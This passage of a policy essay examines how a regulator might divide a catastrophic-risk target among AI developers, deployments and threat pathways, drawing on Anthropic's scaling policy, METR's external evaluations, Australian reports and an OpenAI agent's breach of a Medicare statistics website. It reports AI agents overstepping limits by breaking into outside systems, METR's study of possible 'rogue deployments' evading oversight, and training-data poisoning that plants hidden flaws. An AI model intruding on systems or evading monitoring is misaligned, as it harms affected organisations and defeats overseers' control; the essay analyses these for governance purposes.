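| One share lapses | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If the merged company keeps both shares, a developer can buy a larger allowance by taking over a failing rival. If the regulator instead divides the total equally again, a merged company that was using its full 6 must cut its risk by a third, while its competitors may raise theirs by a third. Equal division would also reward any developer that split into independent companies. Letting one share lapse lowers the total permitted risk but discourages mergers that might improve security. Letting the merged company keep both shares is probably the least bad rule, provided that the regulator also checks whether the merger has changed the risk. For example, once the two companies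 share a network, one intruder might reach both sets of weights.

### Which arguments for regulating companies support shares

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue about which organisations a law should cover, not how to divide a numerical target, so each of their premises needs to be re-examined before it can support a division of risk among developers.

One argument for dividing by developer is that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the developer's other systems and its staff. A rule about the properties of released models would not cover any of these risks.

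Such a rule would also miss models that are more dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has some. Suppose the agent alone poses a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the weaker model 0.5 in 10,000, but having both in one company brings the total to 4 in 10,000. Both models would pass a limit of 2 in 10,000 per model, but a limit of 3 in 10,000 for the company would require the developer to separate them or make one of them safer.

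This premise supports risk shares better than any of the others, because a developer controls its own security, hiring and internal use. It is much weaker for anything that happens outside the company. A malicious user could pair Alder's agent with Birch's biology model, and the extra risk would belong in neither company's total, or in both.

Released weights are harder to account for because the developer can't recall them. Suppose Birch has a share of 3 in 10,000 and publishes the weights of a model that poses a risk of 2 in 10,000. Two years later, better tools for removing safeguards have raised that risk to 4 in 10,000. Birch is now over its share, and would remain so even if it shut down. If the regulator stopped counting weights that can't be recalled, a developer could remove a risk from its account by publishing the model. It seems better to count the highest annual risk the model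 is likely to reach against the developer's share at release. Birch's model would then have counted as 4 in 10,000 from the start, and Birch would have had to keep the weights private. Even this rule fails if a developer goes bankrupt after releasing a model, because people could still use the model but no company would be accountable for it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's next premise is that the frontier developers (five to ten in the United States when they wrote in 2025) will change much less from year to year than their models. They think AI is more like banking than drug making. American law regulates new drugs one by one, and what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. But a financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail.

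A regulator that supervises companies also never has to define what counts as a new model. It can require each developer to report regularly on dangerous capabilities in anything it is training, storing or using. Between reports, the developer would disclose any decision likely to substantially increase capability or risk, whether it calls the result a new model, an update or a new product.

A short and stable list of companies also makes risk shares easier to assign, because the number of sources stays fairly steady. But it doesn't make the risk easier to measure, and the comparison with banks suggests that a yearly estimate of a developer's risk could be out of date within a week.

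Their last premise is that spending is a workable trigger. Their sample law counts what a developer spent in the previous calendar year or plans to spend in the current one. A spending trigger spares start-ups, and legislators without technical training can follow budgets more easily than model architectures. These are good reasons to use spending to decide whom to supervise, but they don't support shares based on spending, which would give the largest risk allowance to whoever had the most money.

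A newcomer that built a capable model cheaply would escape the trigger. Suppose the cost of reaching a given ability level falls by two-thirds each year. A model that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost about $37 million in three years, and its developer would not be on the regulator's list. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about shell companies. They admit they have no very good answer to risks from AI behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread widely. Strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, so they recommend massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They still want special rules for the largest developers, whose models would pose risks of their own.

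A law that sets which developers are covered can leave small ones for later legislation, but a risk target has to account for them from the start because it applies to the total risk. As with training runs below a compute threshold, the regulator would have to set aside part of the target for companies it does not supervise, and reduce the large developers' shares further as the small ones became more capable.

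One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's arguments against model-based rules also counts against shares. If a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, they point out, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. A developer with a numerical share has the same reason, since every danger it discovers uses up some of its allowance. If the regulator relied on developers' own estimates, a company could appear safer by looking for fewer dangers.

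Shares also affect who can become a developer. If every newcomer gets an equal share, investors might found companies just to obtain a share. If newcomers have to wait until an incumbent gives up part of its share, incumbents can keep competitors out by refusing. Dividing in proportion to present risk entrenches incumbents even more, because it gives the largest share to the most reckless of them and nothing to companies that have not started yet. A regulator could reserve a small share for entrants that pass a security inspection, but the incumbents' shares would have to be smaller.

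### Making one organisation answer

Nuclear law has an established way to assign liability when many companies contribute to one danger. A reactor has a designer, a builder, many suppliers and an operator. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, victims of an accident can claim compensation only from the operator, a rule lawyers call "channelling" liability. Victims do not have to prove that the operator was at fault. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and governments may cap what it owes.

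With channelling, victims don't have to sue dozens of companies that all blame one another. It also lets insurers concentrate on the plant instead of writing a separate policy for every manufacturer of pumps and valves. The operator can recover its losses from a supplier if their contract says so, or from an individual who caused the damage deliberately.

A similar rule for AI would make Alder liable for its contractors and its cloud host, and leave Alder to recover its losses from them by contract. The convention also addresses two other problems that AI regulators would face. If someone steals nuclear material, victims can still claim against the operator that lost it for up to twenty years after the theft. The convention also lets governments choose the unit, by allowing a country to treat several installations that one operator runs on the same site as a single installation.

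The comparison is weaker where developers lack the control that a reactor operator has. An operator runs its reactor every day, whereas a developer may not know what a customer has connected to its model. If the developer alone had to pay, customers would have less reason to be careful. Nuclear suppliers get similar protection, but they do not usually decide how the reactor runs.

Making one company liable also does not ensure that it can pay. Japanese law made Tepco, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, liable without limit, and a Tokyo court rejected a suit against the companies that had supplied the reactors. Tepco owed far more compensation than it could afford, so the government created a body to finance the payments. An AI catastrophe that killed a million people would bankrupt almost any developer, so the prospect of liability would deter developers much less than the size of the harm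 would justify.

Channelling determines who pays after an accident but does not limit how much risk anyone may create beforehand. A system of risk shares can still borrow the practice of naming one duty holder in advance and leaving it to make contracts with everyone else.

### Anthropic gives up a limit of its own

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for one company to keep to a limit when its competitors have none. Since 2023 it has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Earlier versions committed it to safeguards that would keep the absolute risk from its models at acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, ended that commitment.

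Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which no party can get the result they all prefer by acting alone, because the overall risk depends on several developers. If one developer paused to install safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

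The argument depends on how much risk a developer's pause would add elsewhere. Suppose a target of 10 in 10,000 is split equally among five developers, so each is allowed 2. Alder and three others each pose a risk of 2, but the fifth is careless and poses a risk of 8, so the total is 16. If Alder stopped work and nobody else changed course, the total would fall to 14. If Alder's customers and staff moved to the fifth developer and raised its risk by 1, the total would be 15, and the pause would still help. If they raised it by 3, the total would be 17, and the pause would make things worse. Nobody has a good estimate of this effect, and every developer has a commercial reason to believe that it is large.

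The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could automate AI research, for example, the company's plans include keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats. The industry-wide recommendation is more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that its models would not significantly raise the risk of users causing a catastrophe, even users who are backed by a leading state and might steal the weights. Anthropic says it will promote such recommendations but cannot commit to following them alone.

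Anthropic does make two promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay development until it does. Neither promise applies when some rivals are careless, which is the case that prompted the change.

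In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund give a mixed verdict on the policy, speaking for neither Anthropic nor their own institute, GovAI. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with an unacceptable risk. They think a pause would have been a credible alarm that might have moved governments to act, and that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk while defending the release will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

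They note, however, that the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors lacked similar safeguards. The change is therefore partly in where Anthropic starts. It used to begin with strict future safeguards and could relax them if others were lax; now it begins with weaker ones and will add to them if others are strict or it has a clear lead. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, likewise says in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that people could easily mistake it for a binding promise. Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. They add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very costly safeguards or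 a pause. Numerical shares would create the same incentive.

Events since then have answered some of this criticism. Williams and Freund had said that, by its own logic, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. In November, its chief executive outlined legislation with five elements, including mandatory risk assessments, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). At the end of that month, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing general release does not by itself stop training or internal use, both of which would still count towards a developer's share.

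### What a Risk Report covers

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. No other developer's policy comes as close to an account of the whole company's risk. The details below come from the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still the version on Anthropic's policy page in early December.

Each report covers every model that is publicly available on its coverage date, which is no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers a model that only Anthropic uses if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, either from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research is always covered. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal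 model poses much greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Version 3.0 instead compared internal models with the public ones.

For each kind of threat, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards, then assess the overall risk. If it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, it must say so, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' AI. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on how little a model adds to that risk, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks down the risk by threat. Its misalignment analysis focuses on two models and covers the others more briefly.

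The test for internal models can leave out part of a company's total risk. Suppose Anthropic had five internal models, each exactly as risky as the riskiest model in its last report. None would exceed the earlier risk, so none would have to be included unless it was doing large-scale autonomous research, but running all five could add a great deal to the total. The test also covers only misalignment and automated research, so the danger that a thief would use an unreleased model to design a pathogen would not be enough to require including that model.

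The policy also does not require Anthropic to give a probability. A regulator could learn from a Risk Report which risks Anthropic considers low and why, but could not subtract those assessments from a target of 10 in 10,000.

### What outside evaluators can see

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, which may be private. Anthropic has also gone beyond these formal reviews, mostly by working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

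METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess regularly whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. METR ran the pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls the exercise "entity-based rather than model-specific", meaning that it follows a calendar and examines what each company does internally, whether or not the company releases anything.

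Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and confidential information on how it used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the companies' AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

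The pilot's terms gave the companies a lot of control. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central, partly to preserve its working relationships, and that it avoided obvious comparisons between companies. The missing comparisons matter for risk shares because a regulator has to compare companies to divide a target sensibly among them.

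Access became much deeper in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access, and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

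The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with access can therefore accept a company's overall conclusion and still disagree about how close it is to danger. METR's reviews can also lead to corrections. After its May review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report.

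Redactions can limit how much of a developer's risk assessment the public can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR cannot judge whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

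The company's reason is fair, because publishing a faster way to train AI could raise the total risk. A government regulator could avoid most of the problem by reading the full evidence in confidence, as bank examiners do. But it would need the same access to every developer. Otherwise, it could not tell whether a difference between its findings about two companies reflected the risk or the access.

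A month before the access began, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit. Anthropic's policy does bar people with family, romantic or household ties to its staff from conducting the formal external reviews of its Risk Reports. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator invited in by a developer can report that the developer is over its share, but only a regulator with legal powers could force the developer back within it.

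Even a regulator with those powers and full access to a developer's offices would see only part of what the developer's models do. Employee-like access can reveal how Anthropic guards its weights and supervises its own agents, but much less about a bank or hospital that has connected an Anthropic model to its own systems and decided which actions the model may take without human approval.

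## Dividing by deployment

A bank that connects Alder's model to its payment system creates a risk that Alder may know little about. A hospital that uses the same model to summarise notes creates a much smaller risk. If the deployment is the unit of account, the bank and the hospital each hold a share of the risk target and have to stay within that share. But "deployment" has at least four meanings, which give very different counts of how many deployments there are.

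### Four ways to count

"Deployment" can mean a developer's decision to release a model, or a firm building that model into a product. It can also mean a developer using a model internally, for example to write code or guard its network, even if it never releases the model. Engineers sometimes use the word for a single running agent, a copy of the model that works through a task with tools such as a web browser.

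The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, relayed an example of a single agent causing trouble. An AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

Suppose a regulator allots Alder's model a risk of 6 in 10,000 a year and divides it equally among the model's deployments. Alder serves the model to 1,000 firms, 200 of which have two products built on it. Alder also uses the model for five purposes of its own, and about 60,000 agents based on it are running at any moment.

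| What counts as one deployment | Number | Equal share of the 6 in 10,000 | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A release decision | 1 | 6 in 10,000 | Alder's use of the model before release |
| A customer's product | 1,200 | 1 in 2 million | Alder's own uses |
| An internal use | 5 | 1.2 in 10,000 | All the customers |
| A running agent | 60,000 | 1 in 100 million | Uses without agents, such as simple chat |

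Customers' products and internal uses come closest to what matters here, which is a model at work in a particular setting. A regulator could count both, for a total of 1,205 sources. To decide whether something is one product or two, the regulator could ask whether the firm can switch off one part and leave the other running.

An annual share of the risk is poorly suited to a running agent. Many agents finish within minutes, and one agent can start others, so the number of agents could double within an hour. The regulator could instead limit the risk per hour, as aviation regulators do. With 60,000 agents running all year, it could allow a risk of about one in a trillion per agent-hour.

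### Same weights, different risks

The main reason to count deployments is that the same weights can be nearly harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A hospital might have staff read every summary a model writes before using it, while a laboratory might let the same model order DNA and run equipment without asking anyone. A product open to the anonymous public attracts more malicious users than one with a few hundred vetted customers, and a customer that pays for more computing power per answer gets a more capable system. After one incident with a rogue agent, an expert commenting on Scimex, a science news site, said that no single benchmark score can capture a danger that develops over a sequence of actions, and that a system may behave very differently if someone changes its tools, access, time or safeguards.

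Deployments are also easy to change. The laboratory can require a person to approve each DNA order, or stop using the model. Alder can cut off one customer without affecting the other 999.

Equal shares would suit deployments badly, though, because a few of them probably create most of the risk. Leaving aside Alder's own uses, suppose ten of the 1,200 products have dangerous tools and pose a risk of 0.6 in 10,000 each, while the other 1,190 pose a risk of 0.001 in 10,000 each. The total is about 7.2 in 10,000, so it has to fall by 1.2 to meet the allotment of 6. Cutting the risk of the ten products by a fifth would be enough.

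But an equal share is only 0.005 in 10,000. The ten would have to cut their risk by more than 99%, and would probably close, while nearly all of the allotment went to products that don't need it. Dividing in proportion to present risk would make every product cut its risk by a sixth, including the 1,190 that add very little. A regulator would do better to sort deployments into classes and give larger shares to the few that need dangerous tools for something valuable.

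### The argument for regulating uses

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) argues for regulating AI by its use, and starts by comparing two vehicles. A Ford F-150 pickup is heavier and more powerful than a small Fiat, but experienced drivers taking F-150s down a narrow street at 10 mph are less dangerous than inexperienced teenagers driving Fiats at 90. Both vehicles have to obey the same speed limits, whatever their horsepower.

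Their technical argument is about training data. A model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may do badly on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, and fine-tuning cannot fully fix the mismatch. They want developers to disclose what their training data cover and where the data came from, so that an industry body or a government institute can rate how well a model suits different uses, with some ratings expiring sooner than others.

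This argument is persuasive for the harms Frazier and Reddie mostly discuss, such as bias and unreliable answers, but weaker for catastrophes. They grant that computing power may be a rough proxy for capability in models that could do autonomous science or design synthetic organisms, and a regulator of catastrophic risk would worry most about such models. A suitability rating could help a regulator sort deployments into classes, but it isn't a probability of harm, and someone would still have to decide how much risk each class is allowed to pose. Frazier and Reddie expect any effective regime to combine several approaches, perhaps with compute thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny of the data.

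The comparison with cars also assumes that drivers can see how fast they are going. Users of an AI model often can't see the equivalent.

### What users cannot know

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the most worrying traits, such as a tendency to deceive, would form while a developer trains the model. The firms that later use it generally could not detect such a trait or deal with it competently. The model might even blackmail or defraud them.

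Adding up the risks that firms report also gives the wrong total when the model they share has a hidden flaw. One attack that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe puts malicious text into a model's training data, so that the model malfunctions after some later event. Suppose the chance of this happening to Alder's model in a given year is 1 in 10,000, and that all 1,200 products would then fail together. If every firm reported the risk as its own, the reports would add up to 12%, although the chance of the disaster is 0.01%. If no firm could detect the flaw, none would report it and the total would be zero. It makes more sense to count the risk once and assign it to Alder.

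Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to the burden on users. Their main example is Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. The bill would have required AI developers, distributors, and companies that use AI to write risk management plans and "algorithmic impact assessments" for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and healthcare. At least a dozen American states have seen proposals with the same basic framework.

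Such paperwork might be reasonable for a bank that lets software decide on loans. But the bill defined a decision so broadly that it took in the small choices leading up to the final one. An employer that advertises a job on social media relies on an algorithm to choose who sees the advertisement, so posting it could plausibly have required both documents. Using a language model to help draft the job description might have done so too. (Ball and Ramakrishnan's employer is a small business, although by their own account the bill exempted those, so the example fits a larger company better.)

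Ball and Ramakrishnan add that, for the assessments, companies would have had to answer technical questions that even AI researchers might struggle with. Some companies would have avoided AI, and others would have left every decision about it to senior managers. They think this would have slowed the experiments through which a new technology becomes useful.

HB 1709 was mainly about discrimination and contained no numerical limits, so it is only indirect evidence about risk shares. Still, a share would probably be harder for users to comply with than an impact assessment. A dental practice can describe how it uses a chatbot, at some expense, but it cannot show that the chatbot's chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 2 million a year. Across an economy with millions of small users, the shares would be even smaller and nobody could enforce them. The regulator could instead let Alder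 hold one pooled share for all customers on its standard terms, and give separate shares only to firms that want to remove safeguards or add dangerous tools.

### Harm before release

A regulator that counted only releases or customers' products would miss what happens inside the developer. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an incident in which OpenAI had tested a combination of models, including an internal prototype, on a benchmark of their maximum hacking ability. During the test, the models got into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models and data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said the intrusion lasted for days and OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained it.

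A model used internally can also pass its faults on to whatever it builds or guards. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that creates new models, or monitors its own security, with a model that does not share its aims. Customers would not be using that model, so they could not report problems with it. One developer now publishes reports on its whole company, but these cover only some of its internal models.

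It would be safer to count any run with access to outside systems as an internal deployment, including tests meant only to find out what the model can do, and to leave out runs on a sealed computer. A model that can reach the internet can do the same damage whether its developer calls the work research, testing or business.

### Open-weight copies

Suppose Birch publishes the weights of a model, which then poses a total risk of 4 in 10,000 a year. Copies on commercial hosting services account for 1 of the 4, firms that run the model openly on their own servers for 0.5, and copies on private machines for 2.5. Every private copy has an owner who may be legally responsible for it, but the regulator does not know who or how many the owners are.

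If the regulator wants the model's total down to 2, no division among deployments can achieve it, because closing every host and every known firm's copy would still leave 2.5 from private copies. Strict rules for the hosts might also lead some of their users to switch to private copies. If that raised the private risk from 2.5 to 3, closing the hosts would reduce the total by only half as much as it seemed to.

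Ansari's survey of controls on running models explains why the private copies are so much harder. It separates four parties who may each cause trouble: the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the person who uses it, and anyone who fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the weights, but controls outside the model, such as a host's right to close an account, can survive it. A private machine has no host, so it may have no controls left once the owner has removed the model's own safeguards.

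Fifteen of the twenty controls in Ansari's survey rely on technology that commercial providers already use. But the survey's ratings assume a cooperative deployer and a user of low or medium skill. No control is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The survey treats model copies on consumer hardware as a gap in its coverage.

A registry would leave some of the same gap. Hadfield wants developers to register advanced models and buyers to check the registration. Hadfield says that whether a business should have to check when it downloads an open-weight model purely for internal work depends on how dangerous such models are. Even a strict rule would reach only businesses that obey it.

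The regulator can't enforce shares for copies it can't reach, so it is better to assign their risk to Birch at release, as a division by developer would. For open-weight models, release is the only kind of deployment through which the regulator can control most of the risk.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The direct harm was small, but the case is useful because it is unusually well documented.

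*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) is based on documents the government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was given the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found that the Medicare site's server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information.

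The breach involved no deployments if the regulator counts release decisions or customers' products, and one if it counts internal uses. Even the count of one is debatable, because OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened during "internal training and evaluation". If the agent was still in training, a regulator that divided risk by training run would attribute the breach to that run. A regulator that used both units would have to make sure the breach was counted exactly once.

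Responsibility was easy to assign because OpenAI had both built the model and set it running. The company apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testified in person before a parliamentary committee. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon admitted the company should have told the affected organisations much sooner. If a hospital had deployed the same agent, it and OpenAI could have blamed each other.

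Legal responsibility was less clear. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reforms, which might include a "failure to prevent" offence. As described, this offence would apply to a company that develops a model and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the model's harmful conduct. It would therefore apply to the developer even when a customer had deployed the agent.

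At least two organisations could have prevented the breach. OpenAI could have kept the public models' safeguards on, restricted which sites the agent could visit, or watched it as it worked. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, could have fixed the flaw, and Kwon told the committee that the break-in was "not super-sophisticated". CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government has since ordered departments to review the security of outdated systems. If departments fix the flaws they find, the risk from OpenAI's agents will fall without OpenAI doing anything. It still seems right to assign the risk mainly to OpenAI, because it chose to send out an agent without the usual safeguards, and Services Australia had no say in that decision or warning of it.

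OpenAI held almost all of the record. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the company said it learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing misaligned activity by its models. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws, and Services Australia's staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Kwon agreed that without the email the breach might never have become known.

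The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. It also concluded that developers have the clearest view of what their models do, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome such a rule. Without mandatory reporting, a regulator counting OpenAI's incidents would have missed this breach for nearly three months.

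### What logs and incident rates can show

A regulator can learn from usage logs how often people use a deployment, which tools the model calls, how often it attempts improper actions and whether a safeguard works. For example, if a bank starts requiring human approval for large payments and the number of improper attempts that succeed drops from 40 a month to two, the bank has good evidence that it has reduced that particular danger.

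Reading the logs can be very expensive. By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help search about 50 petabytes of data for misaligned behaviour, using around 7,000 dedicated chips. It had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents. Its earlier review had covered "billions" of runs. If that meant 5 billion, and each organisation represented one incident, the rate would be one in 50 million runs. This estimate is rough because the search was unfinished, one organisation may have had several incidents, and the two figures come from different stages of the work. The rate also depends on how thoroughly a company searches its logs.

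Logs have other problems. As Ansari points out, monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. A malicious user can spread a suspicious project over many accounts, and a dishonest deployer can lie about which model it runs. Private copies of open-weight models produce no logs that a regulator can see.

Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to help. If n independent trials pass without a catastrophe, the highest risk per trial, p, consistent with that record at the usual 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. After one year without a catastrophe, Alder's 1,200 products could therefore still pose a risk of up to 1 in 400 each. Showing that each was within a share of 1 in 2 million would take about 5,000 such years, and no product would stay the same for that long.

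Counting agents or single runs makes the number of units much larger but adds no evidence. However finely a regulator divides a year's activity, one year without a catastrophe cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, an average of nearly three catastrophes a year from all of it combined.

Analysts can make more progress by starting from smaller incidents and estimating how often one would escalate. Suppose agents break into 100 organisations a year. If one break-in in a million leads to a catastrophe, the annual risk is 1 in 10,000. If one in 10,000 does, the annual risk is 1 in 100. Logs can supply the number of break-ins, but they provide almost no evidence about the chance of escalation, which accounts for the hundredfold difference between these two estimates.

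### Registering agents

Each share of the risk must also be assigned to someone, and an agent may not have an obvious owner. Hadfield uses an example from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, who suggested testing agents by giving one $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Such an agent might sign contracts with suppliers, set prices and hire people. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would need to know whom to sue.

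The law solved a similar problem for companies by making them register. Someone with a claim against a company can look up in a public record who will accept the legal papers, instead of tracking down its shareholders. Hadfield proposes that if legislators make the user or the developer liable for what an agent does, they should also require every agent to be publicly linked to an accountable person or business. The registry would have to be public because a private scheme binds only its members. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, which would give the government the same off-switch for agents as for models.

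Hadfield thinks the law may eventually go further and treat agents as legal persons that can own property and be sued directly. They would then need assets or insurance to pay claims. This seems worse for dividing risk, because it would make splitting very easy. A firm could create a new agent for each dangerous task, give it a little money and leave it liable for any harm. Naming the person or firm behind the agent avoids this and lets the regulator add up all the agents that one owner runs.

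Registration would work best for agents that need other people's consent, such as one that buys supplies or opens a bank account. The agent that entered the Medicare site needed nobody's consent, since the server carried out a stranger's instructions without a password and would not have required a registration number either.

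## Dividing by threat pathway

For the breach of the Medicare site to become a catastrophe, an attacker would also have had to get from that server to systems that people's lives depend on and damage them faster than staff could restore them. A threat pathway includes the breach and all of those later steps. A regulator that divides its target by pathway might give one share to biological attacks, another to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and another to loss of control over AI, regardless of which models and companies are involved.

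### How broad a pathway should be

Koessler and colleagues suggest sorting risks by type of harm, such as deaths or economic damage, and then perhaps by how the harm comes about, so that deaths from biological attacks are separate from deaths from cyberattacks. A regulator could go much further and list every kind of attacker and method. A lone biologist growing a known virus and a state laboratory engineering a new one would then be separate pathways.

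Readers of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report have already counted its threats differently. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three threat models: misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, counts four, because it separates novel weapons from known ones. Anthropic also divides misalignment into eight pathways of its own. If a regulator split a target of 10 in 10,000 equally among the entries, the shares (in 10,000) would be:

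| Way of counting | Entries | Misalignment | Automated research | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threat models | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Novel and known weapons separate | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Eight misalignment pathways as well | 11 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The danger is the same in every row. Splitting a pathway doesn't directly give any company an extra share, as splitting a model can. But a developer whose models are unusually hard to control would do much better under the longest list of pathways, so it would have a reason to lobby for that list.

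Splitting a pathway is worse when the regulator sets a limit for each pathway without first fixing a total, because the split can raise the total risk permitted. Koessler and colleagues' point that narrower limits should be stricter applies here, as it did to the separate launch hazards. Suppose the regulator divides biological attack, which has a limit of 4 in 10,000, into four narrower pathways. Their limits should average 1 in 10,000 to keep the total the same. If each keeps the old limit, the permitted risk rises to 16 in 10,000.

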